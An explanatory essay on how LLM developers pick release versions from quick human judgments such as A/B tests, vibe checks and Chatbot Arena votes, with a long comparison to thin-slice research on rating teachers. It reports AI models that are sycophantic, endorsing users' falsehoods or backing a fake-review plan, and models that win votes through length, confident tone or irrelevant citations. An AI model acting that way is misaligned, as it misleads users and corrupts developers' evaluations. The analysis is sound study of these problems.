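# How quick human judgments shape which AI model versions get released

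## How developers choose among versions of a model, and how the choice can go wrong

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, build many versions, or variants, of each model and release few of them. Variants differ because engineers change the training data, method or settings, and because they save copies of a model (checkpoints) at intervals during a single training run. Developers compare variants before choosing which to release. Part of the comparison is automatic, with a program that runs each variant on fixed questions and checks the answers. The rest depends on people who look at some answers and react to them. These people may be paid raters, employees, ordinary users or visitors to a public website, and they usually spend between a second and a few minutes on each judgment.

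Developers rely on these quick judgments because automatic tests often don't show which version is better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 and scored almost the same on the headline tests. Nathan Lambert observes in *Lecture 12* of a course on training language models that people found the real differences by using the two models. Many requests also have no checkable answer. But a person can like an answer for its tone, length or flattery, none of which makes it correct.

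The best-known form of this problem is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user who needs correction or criticism. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower, measurable definition: the average rate at which a model's answers endorse a falsehood when the user's prompt states or implies one. This definition excludes factual errors that the user did not suggest. Other researchers also count undeserved praise and emotional validation. Their broader definition matters for chatbots because much of what people write to them contains no factual claim to check.

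### From many variants to one release

Microsoft has published an unusually complete account of one such choice. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how developers replaced several specialised models with one in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests edits while a programmer types. The first phase alone took 15 runs of training on example edits and 173 runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and a grader scores its attempts. Eventually, the team sampled a checkpoint every 100 training steps and tested each on just 19 cases, drawn from failures staff had run into themselves. Another language model graded the results. Checkpoints that passed went on to four larger automatic benchmarks, then to staff who used them in their own work and to larger studies with human evaluators.

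The last stage was the A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they respond. Microsoft's tests ran for five to fourteen days, most of them for at least a week. In the first phase, fourteen candidates reached this stage and one was released.

A two-week test of a model is made up of very short judgments. A programmer sees a suggestion and accepts it, dismisses it or keeps typing. Microsoft also counts how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes, but it doesn't follow any suggestion for longer. These reactions depend on how a suggestion is presented as well as what it contains. With the model unchanged, stopping ignored suggestions from popping up again cut dismissals per user by 22%. When Microsoft surveyed about 200 heavy users on whether a later candidate was better than what they had before,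 22 of the 25 who replied had noticed no difference.

In the staff trials, people noticed faults in most of the first-phase candidates that fell short, such as code inserted a line or two away from where it belonged. Neither the benchmarks of the time nor the A/B tests had detected the misplaced insertions, which led to the creation of the 19-case screen.

Chat models go through similar stages; OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists automatic tests, hands-on sessions, safety checks and small A/B tests. Staff at several companies call the hands-on part a vibe check, an informal test of how a model feels to use. Customers with early access run vibe checks too. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* describes engineers at the software company Lovable booking time for them on Claude Opus 4.6, and staff at another firm, bolt.new, holding back their first impressions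 to avoid swaying one another.

Developers can also draw on the votes of strangers on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and, since January 2026, Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, for a tie or for "both are bad". Judging which of two answers to the same prompt is better is called a pairwise comparison. The site has also let some developers test unreleased variants in private. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a developer typically ends up with several finalists of similar overall quality, each better at something, and a clear lead on the leaderboard can decide which one is released. Companies evidently value the service. Arena reached revenue of about $100 million a year within about eight months of starting to sell A/B testing to businesses, according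 to Lambert's *Lecture 8*.

Developers still have to choose which version to release after scoring the candidates. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) is a small Tamil language model whose developers fixed a selection rule in advance, but no checkpoint satisfied it. They waived one failed item and read outputs by hand, with mixed results, and the first author then picked the release. *Paritok-4B* (2026) is a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. Its developers chose the only checkpoint that passed all four trials on real work, although their published scores favoured another.

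Some newer steps need no human rater. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers take past conversations, remove the old model's last answer, have the candidate version write a new one, and count undesirable behaviours. Their forecasts typically differed from the rates after launch by a factor of 1.5. This helps developers catch a version that misbehaves more than about once in 200,000 messages, but they still use quick human judgments to choose between two well-behaved versions.

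*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of 1.3 turns per conversation and 269 tokens (word fragments) per answer. Two answers of that length come to around 400 English words, which take under two minutes to read in full. For *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025), researchers limited raters to two minutes per response to imitate users in a hurry. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions, but even they judged the answers without first acting on them.

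### Ratings in training, and the formula behind the scores

Human preferences also shape the variants before anyone compares them, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjusts the main model to earn higher predicted scores, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical small contract for such ratings as costing about $500,000 and delivering weekly batches over six weeks. The reward model combines accuracy, tone, length and taste into a single number, which training then strongly optimizes. So if raters favor agreeable answers, that bias can enter twice, once when the developer trains the variants and again when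 people choose among them.

Reward models and Chatbot Arena mostly use the same formula to turn comparisons into scores. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. If model X has score x and model Y has score y, then

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

and fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only the gap matters, so Arena is free to stretch and shift the scores onto a friendlier scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. Take two models at 1,270 and 1,200. The gap is 70 points, and the chance that the higher one wins a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−70/400)), or 60%. The lower model still wins four votes in ten.

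A single score per model is less reliable for the comparison a developer most needs, a new version against the old one. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the better of two closely related models wins more often than their scores imply. Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against common opponents imply 60.3%. This is probably because near-copies share most of their quirks, so a vote between them depends on the few details where they differ. For two versions of the same model, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes about 76%. The size of the effect depends on how ties are treated, and versions of one model tie in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Counting direct votes between two versions is therefore a better way to compare them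 than subtracting their leaderboard scores.

### What picking the winner does to accuracy

Suppose a developer has ten variants and releases the one with the highest quick score, S. Let L stand for likability, or how much raters enjoy a variant's answers, and A for accuracy, or how often the answers are right. Both are standardised, so that 0 is the average variant and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Let

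S = 0.6L + 0.2A + noise

with just enough noise to give S a variance of 1. The weights are invented for illustration. They describe raters who respond to both qualities and three times as strongly to likability. S is then a proxy for accuracy, a measure that stands in for the result one cares about.

On average, the best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the variant with the best quick score (S) therefore changes accuracy (A) by an average of 1.54 times the covariance between A and S. That covariance is 0.2 + 0.6r, where r is the correlation between likability and accuracy among the variants. If r is zero, accuracy rises by 1.54 × 0.2 = 0.31 and likability by 0.92, so selecting by the quick score improves accuracy, but inefficiently. If r is −0.5, the covariance is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so likability rises by 0.77 and accuracy falls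 by 0.15, even though every rater gives accuracy some positive weight. Accuracy falls whenever r is below −1/3.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't assume bell curves. Picking the highest-scoring of N candidates changes the expected value of any trait by N times the covariance between that trait and U^(N−1), where U is a candidate's percentile on the score. They describe a program picking among N answers to one prompt, but the mathematics is the same for picking among variants. To test the result, they used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for prompts containing a user's mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As the number of answers to pick from grew, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

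Likability and accuracy may conflict among variants partly because of the earlier screening, even though good answers in general are presumably often pleasant too. If automatic tests and staff trials leave only finalists of about the same overall quality, as Singh and colleagues describe, then a finalist that stands out in one respect probably lags in another. A negative correlation can therefore appear among the finalists even if the original pool had none. Its strength has to be measured and will differ from one set of variants to the next.

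A single round of selection does little damage, but developers build on the versions they select. In the Copilot project, each new stage of reinforcement learning started from the checkpoint the team had selected in the previous stage. The table shows five rounds of ten variants, where each round starts from the last winner and adds new variation of the same size.

| Correlation between L and A | L, one round | A, one round | L, five rounds | A, five rounds |
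|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.92 | +0.31 | +4.62 | +1.54 |
| −0.33 | +0.82 | 0 | +4.10 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +0.77 | −0.15 | +3.85 | −0.77 |

The units are standard deviations among the variants of one round, which may be small in absolute terms. If one standard deviation is one percentage point of accuracy, the bottom row is a loss of 0.15 points per round and about three quarters of a point after five rounds. The loss in a single round would be too small to notice, because a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error above one point for a model that gets 80% right.

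Repeating the selection also raises S more than adding variants to a single round does. Choosing the best of fifty variants once raises S by 2.25 standard deviations, while choosing the best of ten in each of five successive rounds, also fifty variants in total, raises it by 7.7.

The example assumes that the quantities follow normal distributions, that the ten variants are independent draws, and that the weights, the spread and the correlation stay the same from round to round. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so ten of them offer less choice than ten independent variants would. Raters may also tire of charm as models gain more of it, which would shrink the weight on L. The calculation also leaves out vetoes, so it shows only the effect of quick scores with no other restraint. Microsoft refuses to ship a candidate that causes a statistically significant drop in certain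 protected measures, and a developer with a good accuracy test could do the same.

### Noise and systematic preference

A quick score can mislead because of random noise, or because raters systematically favour likable answers. The remedies differ.

Human comparisons of model answers are noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was smaller than the margin of error on each score, which was around 20 points, but a developer who thought the copies were different versions would have had an apparent winner. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large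 Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing a few human judgments can change which models rank highest.

Real release decisions can depend on gaps like this. The developers of *PAN 2* (2026), a model that simulates environments, asked reviewers to compare three ways of blending its checkpoints. The blend they released ranked first, 17.7 points ahead of the next best, but the 95% interval for that lead ran from 34 points behind to 91 points ahead. When they restricted the analysis to matched reviewers and cases, the ranking changed.

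Choosing the top scorer compounds the effect of noise through the winner's curse, in which the leader among many noisy measurements tends to look better than it is because luck helped it to the top. In the worked example with r = 0, noise makes up 60% of the variance of S, so it accounts for 0.92 of the winner's 1.54-point lead. If new raters tested the winner again, its score would drop to about 0.62 on average. A/B tests have the same weakness. Microsoft warns that it computed significance levels for each experiment separately, without adjusting for the number of candidates. If fourteen candidates were all exactly as good as the old system, and each was tested on one measure at the usual 5% level, at least one would show a "significant" difference about half the time.

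Collecting more votes solves this problem, but detecting a small lead takes thousands of them. If one variant truly wins 52% of decisive votes against another, a developer needs about 2,400 decisive votes before the 95% margin of error shrinks to two percentage points, the size of its lead over an even split. With 44% of votes going to ties, the developer needs about 4,300 votes in all.

When users systematically prefer the less accurate variant, collecting more votes makes the developer more likely to choose it. If users prefer the more agreeable and less accurate of two variants 55% of the time, the less accurate one comes out ahead in about 82% of contests with 100 votes and in more than 99.9% of contests with 1,000 votes. The extra votes measure the preference more precisely, so sampling error is less likely to reverse the result. Similarly, in the selection example with r = −0.5, removing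 all the noise increases the accuracy lost in a single round from 0.15 to 0.29.

Some ways of collecting votes may strengthen the preference. On Chatbot Arena, and in apps that ask users for a thumbs up or down, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. If the prompt contains a mistake, the person who made it grades the correction. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings makes models more sycophantic than training on ratings from third parties, though they have not tested this. Using third parties has its own drawback, since, as Lambert notes, somebody has to keep a long conversation going in real time.

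A score with different weights would help. In the linear example, selection raises accuracy only if the weight on accuracy exceeds −r times the weight on likability. At r = −0.5, accuracy must count for more than half as much as likability, and here it counts for a third as much. Recruiting more voters of the same kind doesn't change that ratio. A developer can change it by asking voters to check the facts before they choose, by adding a separate test of accuracy, or by waiting to see how the advice turned out.

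## Teachers judged from clips of thirty seconds or less

Waiting to see how advice turned out takes time, and a well-known line of psychological research suggests that a quick look is often enough. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) gave the field its name. A thin slice is a video, sound recording or transcript of someone's behaviour, under five minutes long, from which observers judge the person. Ambady and Rosenthal gathered 44 studies in which researchers had compared such judgments with separately obtained information, such as whether the person was lying or how supervisors rated a therapist.

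The studies yielded 38 independent results, all positive, with an average correlation of .39 on a scale from −1 to 1. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .39 means that the better-rated of two randomly chosen people also does better on the outcome about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Ambady and Rosenthal found that observing for longer did not make judgments significantly more accurate. The average correlation between judgments and outcomes was .33 when observers had less than half a minute and .45 when they had four to five minutes, but the averages in between rose and fell without a trend. Judgments from thin slices also predicted outcomes about as well as some far more laborious methods. The Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, assessed its officers with psychological tests, practical exercises and interviews, and those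 assessments had a correlation of .26 with job performance.

The comparison of slice lengths is weaker than it looks because only seven of the 38 results came from slices under half a minute, and only four from the longest group. *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses* (Murphy and Hall, 2021) notes that studies with longer slices also differed in the people they filmed and the outcomes they predicted. A fair test would use clips of different lengths showing the same people.

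### Thirteen teachers on silent video

For *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) used tapes of 13 graduate students teaching undergraduate classes at a private university, which had filmed them so that specialists could give them feedback. From each tape of about an hour, they took three silent ten-second clips of the teacher alone, one each from the beginning, middle and end of the class. Nine female undergraduates who did not know the teachers watched the 39 clips and rated the teacher in each on 15 qualities, using a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then compared the average ratings with end-of-semester ratings by the teachers' own students, which covered the quality of the class and the teacher's performance.

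The sum of the 15 ratings correlated at .76 with the students' ratings. In a second study, eight other undergraduates rated silent clips of 13 high school teachers, and the sum of their ratings correlated at .68 with the principal's rating of each teacher. The table gives the correlation for each quality.

| Quality rated from the clips | College teachers: correlation with student ratings | High school teachers: correlation with principal's rating |
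|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | .84 | .58 |
| Confident | .82 | .35 |
| Dominant | .79 | .27 |
| Active | .77 | .41 |
| Enthusiastic | .76 | .62 |
| Likable | .73 | .64 |
| Warm | .67 | .63 |
| Competent | .56 | .47 |
| Supportive | .55 | .74 |
| Professional | .53 | .35 |
| Accepting | .50 | .64 |
| Attentive | .48 | .64 |
| Empathic | .45 | .53 |
| Honest | .32 | .42 |
| Not anxious | .26 | −.12 |

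The teachers' attractiveness explains little of this. Two further raters scored each college teacher's attractiveness from a still image, and adjusting for their scores lowered the overall correlation only from .76 to .74. Movement seems to have mattered more. College teachers who fidgeted with their hands got lower ratings from their students, with a correlation of −.70 between fidgeting and ratings.

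The researchers then cut the clips to five seconds and to two, and showed them to new raters. For the college teachers, the overall correlation was .76 with ten-second clips, .44 with five-second clips and .71 with two-second clips. For the high school teachers, it fell from .68 to .47 to .31. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 13 teachers in a group, even a fall from .68 to .31 could be chance, so the studies can't establish that six seconds of viewing is as good as thirty.

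There are also reasons to expect a correlation below .76 elsewhere. With only 13 teachers, the 95% interval around that figure runs from about .36 to .92. Staff at the university's teaching centre had also picked the teachers to cover a fairly wide range of student ratings, which makes a correlation larger. If these teachers' ratings were spread one and a half times as widely as those of teachers in general, the correlation for teachers in general would be about .61. Finally, the .76 figure uses the average of nine raters' scores. Individual raters agreed with one another only modestly, and their level of agreement implies that a single rater's scores would have correlated with the student ratings at about .49.

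### Whether students learn more from teachers they rate highly

Strangers who watched a teacher for half a minute gave ratings that predicted those of students who had spent a semester with the same teacher. The clips were silent, so the strangers heard nothing the teacher said. The result is good evidence that a first impression of a teacher's manner resembles the impression students end up with, but it doesn't show whether the students learned anything.

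Ambady and Rosenthal wrote that student achievement, adjusted for ability, might be the best measure of teaching, but that such data were very hard to get. They defended student ratings as a substitute because the ratings are stable over time, students agree with one another, colleagues and administrators tend to agree with the students, and earlier research had linked the ratings to how much students learn.

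Much of that last claim rests on *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (Cohen, 1981), which pooled 41 studies of 68 large courses, each divided into sections with different instructors. The studies compared each section's average rating of its instructor with its average achievement, and the correlation was .43 on average. It was higher when students knew their final grades before they rated the instructor, so some of them may have been rewarding a good grade.

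Even if .43 is right, it doesn't follow that the clips predict learning. Suppose clip ratings correlate with student ratings at a, and student ratings correlate with learning at b. The correlation between clip ratings and learning can then lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If strangers' ratings correlate .76 with students' ratings, and students' ratings correlate .43 with learning, then the correlation between strangers' ratings and learning could be anywhere from −.26 to .91. Strangers could be picking up the part of students' ratings that is unrelated to learning, and nobody can tell without measuring learning directly.

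Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, also dispute the .43 correlation. They re-analysed the earlier meta-analyses, including Cohen's, and concluded that small studies and publication bias had produced it. Large studies showed little or no correlation, and when they pooled all the studies of this design, they found no significant relation between ratings and learning. In a course with ten sections, a correlation has to exceed about .63 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to be those whose correlations were inflated by chance, much as luck inflates the score of the top performer among many model variants.

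All these studies have the same problem, which is that students usually choose their teachers. If stronger students choose popular teachers, ratings and exam scores will rise together even when the teaching makes no difference. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by using records from the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to sections of its core courses. The academy also requires all students to take later courses in mathematics, physics and engineering that build on introductory calculus, so a student with a bad calculus professor can't avoid the material afterwards.

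The records covered 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. All sections of calculus followed the same syllabus and took the same exams. The professors marked the exams together, with one marking the first question for every student, another marking the second, and so on, so a lenient professor could do little to raise their own students' scores. Carrell and West estimated each professor's value-added, meaning how much better or worse that professor's students did than comparable students taught by others. They estimated it separately for calculus and for the same students' results in the later courses.

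Professors whom students rated as more effective tended to have higher value-added in calculus (rank correlation .36) but lower value-added in the later courses (−.31). The pattern held for all six evaluation questions that Carrell and West report, including the one about how much students had learned. For each extra point in a professor's average on that question, estimated value-added was 0.59 standard deviations higher in calculus and 0.47 lower in the later courses. The professor who came last on later achievement ranked sixth on student evaluations and seventh on value-added in calculus.

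Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Every professor saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught mainly what it would test, while others taught more broadly. Professors with more than three years' experience had lower value-added in calculus but higher value-added in later courses, which fits this explanation. But students who had come to expect an easy course may also have put less effort into the next one, and students with a disappointing calculus grade may have worked harder to make up for it.

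The evidence that student ratings fail to identify lasting learning is stronger than the evidence that higher ratings go with less of it. Three of the six negative results for later courses are significant only at the 10% level. The published figures are for calculus alone, and in the summary of an earlier version that covered more subjects, Carrell and West call evaluations "poor predictors" of later achievement, a milder finding. Individual professors also had small effects on scores. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations, in calculus or in the later courses.

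Part of the defence of student ratings still holds, because ratings may well follow exam results in the same course, at least in some places. Carrell and West's .36 for the calculus course itself is close to Cohen's .43, and it comes from a better design than most of the studies Cohen pooled. Results from the calculus course alone would have suggested that the students were good judges.

Students can also misjudge how much they learned in a single class, as Louis Deslauriers and colleagues showed at Harvard in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (2019). They randomly assigned introductory physics students either to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to a class where students worked through problems together, then swapped the groups for a second topic. Both classes used the same content and handouts.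 At the end of each class, students reported how much they felt they had learned and then took a test. They scored about half a standard deviation higher after the active classes than after the lectures, but felt they had learned less, by a similar margin. The researchers attribute this partly to the extra mental effort of active learning, which students can mistake for a sign of poor learning. The students had sat through the whole class and took the test almost immediately afterward, so the mismatch can't be explained by a short look or a long delay.

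### When a longer look helps

Carney, Colvin and Hall (2007) returned to the question of length with a better design in *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*. They filmed pairs of college students getting to know each other for five minutes. Then 334 judges watched between five seconds and the full five minutes of these films, with sound, and rated students in them. The researchers scored the judges against personality questionnaires filled in by the filmed students, their friends and their parents; a written intelligence test; and trained coders' ratings of the emotions the students showed.

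Accuracy did rise with time. Averaged over eight qualities, the correlation between a judge's ratings and these criteria went from .17 at five seconds to .28 at one minute and .31 at five minutes. (These are averages for individual judges, which partly explains why they are so much lower than the figures for teachers.) Most of the gain came in the first minute, and it varied greatly from one quality to another:

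| Quality judged | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .22 | .52 | .55 |
| Conscientiousness | .21 | .34 | .39 |
| Agreeableness | .04 | .17 | .21 |
| Intelligence | .24 | .24 | .21 |

Extraversion shows whenever someone talks to a stranger, and judges rated it more accurately the longer they watched. Their estimates of intelligence were better than chance after five seconds, but no more accurate after five minutes than after five seconds. Judges who watched clips from the first minute of the conversation estimated intelligence with an accuracy of .11, compared with .30 for clips from the third minute. Carney and colleagues suggest that this is because people are more nervous at the start.

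Murphy and Hall review other comparisons of this kind. In one set of five studies, researchers coded behaviours such as nodding, smiling and eye contact and used them to predict 33 outcomes. One minute of behaviour predicted somewhat less well than five, and two minutes did nearly as well as five. Short samples work best for frequent, steady behaviour such as gaze. A minute of someone's speaking time often doesn't represent the rest of a conversation well. In a study of mothers playing with their deaf children, three-minute samples misrepresented the full 18 minutes.

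Observation time matters, particularly in the first minute, but the choice of criterion matters more. In Carney and colleagues' experiment, going from five seconds to five minutes raised average accuracy by .14, while accuracy at five minutes differed by .34 between extraversion and intelligence. Students at the Air Force Academy observed their professors for a whole course, and the correlation between their ratings and their learning moved from .36 to −.31 when the researchers changed which exams they counted. The designs are too different for an exact comparison of these numbers, but even a semester of observation didn't make the students good judges of what would help them later.

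### What does not carry over to written answers

The thin-slice studies support one use of quick ratings for a developer choosing among variants of a model, which is learning which variant people will enjoy using. The average of many brief reactions may well predict this, as the average of nine strangers' reactions predicted what students thought of their teachers. The teacher studies probably overstate how accurate the method would be, because the teachers varied widely and the finalists in a release decision usually don't. If a group of teachers varied only half as much as the 13 in the college study, the correlation of .76 would drop to about .50.

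Research on written material is also scarce. In the 1992 meta-analysis, judgments from transcripts alone had an average correlation of .29, against .54 for judgments from the face and body, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Murphy and Hall know of only one study that varied the length of a written sample. In it, readers saw parts of a two-page personal story and judged the personality of the college student who wrote it, with no reason to ask whether the story was true. Reading more helped them judge three of the five traits, but they judged neuroticism worst when they had the whole story, because its final fifth didn't help at all.

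A person's manner is also visible continuously, so a few seconds can represent an hour. A model's tone may be just as steady across answers, so a handful of them can reveal it, but whether the model is correct varies from question to question. A model that gets 80% of questions right will answer five in a row correctly about 33% of the time, and one that gets 90% right will do so about 59% of the time. Someone who tries five questions on each model will often see no difference between them, even if they know all the right answers.

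Extra time in the clip studies gave observers more of the same behaviour to watch, but a person reading a model's answer can use it to look up a date, run the code or redo the arithmetic. The finding that longer observation adds little therefore doesn't show how much a voter would gain from ten minutes of checking.

Manner may be a weaker sign of quality in a model than in a teacher. Ambady and Rosenthal suggest that people judge one another well from brief glimpses partly because expressive behaviour, which is largely unintended and hard to control, reveals attitudes that words can hide. Nobody had coached the 13 college teachers to please the nine undergraduates who would watch their clips. But developers train models on raters' preferences, and a model can learn a confident, warm tone this way even if its answers don't become more accurate.

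## What voters reward on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has a large record of quick judgments about written answers, which research on thin slices mostly lacks. Arena (2026), the company that runs the site, counts more than 82 million votes, including votes on images, video and code. Researchers have released batches of answers with the votes on them, so anyone can check what the winning answers have in common.

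### How a vote works

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names after a visitor types a prompt and votes between two anonymous answers. Visitors can send follow-up prompts to the same two models before voting.

Votes count towards the rankings only if the visitor cast them before seeing the models' names, which stops people from rewarding a favourite company. Arena also discards votes from conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity. In July 2025 these made up less than 4% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

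Voters don't have to check facts, read the answers to the end or give a reason. A vote doesn't record how much better the winner was, so a slight preference for a friendlier tone counts as much as noticing that one answer is dangerously wrong. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of the feedback with developers, so votes may affect models through training as well as through the rankings.

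### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024 the leaderboard put GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best. Claude 3 Opus, which users seemed to like better than its rank implied, was ten places lower. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time tried to work out how much of this came from the way the models wrote. Its method, style control, adds the length and formatting of the answers to the Bradley-Terry fit:

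P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − y + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + g₃d₃ + g₄d₄))

Here x and y are still the two models' scores. Each d measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length in tokens, or the number of lists, headers or bold passages. Each g is a style coefficient, the weight of that feature in voters' choices. For length, d starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then normalises these values to make the coefficients comparable, and fits the scores and coefficients together. A model that wins mainly by writing longer answers gets a lower score than before, because the length term now accounts for some of its wins.

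| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. Lists, headers and bold text get larger coefficients when the fit omits length, presumably because longer answers contain more of them. If the normalisation divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises an answer's chance of beating an equally strong model's answer from 50% to 56%. That is worth 43 points on Arena's scale, more than twice the gap Singh and colleagues found between two copies of the same model.

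The correction changed the rankings considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell, and Claude 3 Opus rose six places, mainly because of the formatting control. Ranks exaggerate the change somewhat, because five models had tied for sixth, so a modest change in score could move one of them past several others.

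LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Longer answers may win because they are better, for instance when a model works through a reasoning problem step by step. In that case, style control takes away credit the model deserves. The correction also does not account for accuracy, so two long answers with the same formatting get the same adjustment even if one of them is false.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* examined whether tone and emojis also affect votes. The researchers used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But cheerful models may also write longer or better answers, and little of the advantage remained after the researchers accounted for length, formatting and the models' strength. The coefficient was +0.029 for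 a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and about zero for emojis, compared with 0.238 for length. Still, controlling for style and tone together lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of the plainer Claude 3.7.

### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation makes an answer look well founded, but readers have to open the link to check whether it supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed votes on 13 models that search the web before answering. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors to a separate tab of Chatbot Arena held 24,069 conversations with pairs of these models and voted in about half.

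Answers with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.209. To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims. The model then judged whether the web page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If these coefficients are also per standard deviation, an advantage of one standard deviation in either kind of citation raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

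The most likely explanation is that most voters didn't open the links. The coefficients don't show that one irrelevant citation is worth as much as one supporting citation, since a standard deviation may be a different number of citations for each type. The analysis is also correlational, so voters may have preferred answers with many irrelevant citations because those answers covered more ground.

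Voters responded to more than an answer's length and number of citations. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet they generally did better. Longer answers had less of an advantage when the user wanted to look up a fact (a coefficient of 0.156, compared with 0.334 overall). Answers that cited Wikipedia tended to lose, possibly because the articles were too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent events. In August 2025 Arena went back to standard Bradley-Terry scores as the default for search, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

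### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length or citations because agreeing with a user is correct when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta first used a language model to label each user claim as valid, invalid, contested, unverifiable or one of a few other types. The model then rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly validating it. They counted an answer as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that called for correction.

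In one of the paper's examples of a moral or interpersonal claim, a landlord ignored black mould for six months while a tenant's daughter fell ill, and the tenant plans to open several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. A sycophantic answer offers sympathy and goes along with the plan. A better answer also offers sympathy, but explains that posting from several accounts means writing fake reviews and suggests one honest, documented review instead.

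The researchers applied this grader to three sets of human choices. Chatbot Arena supplied votes by real users on their own prompts. For HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022, the company asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. For Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, people in five countries chose among four answers. Three of the Meta paper's nine authors helped create that dataset.

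For each pair of answers, the researchers checked whether the preferred one was more, less or equally agreeable. The gap is the percentage of pairs where it was more agreeable minus the percentage where it was less agreeable.

| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 28.4% | 35.5% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 51.8% | 39.6% | 69.8% |
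| Preferred answer less agreeable | 19.8% | 24.9% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all pairs | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

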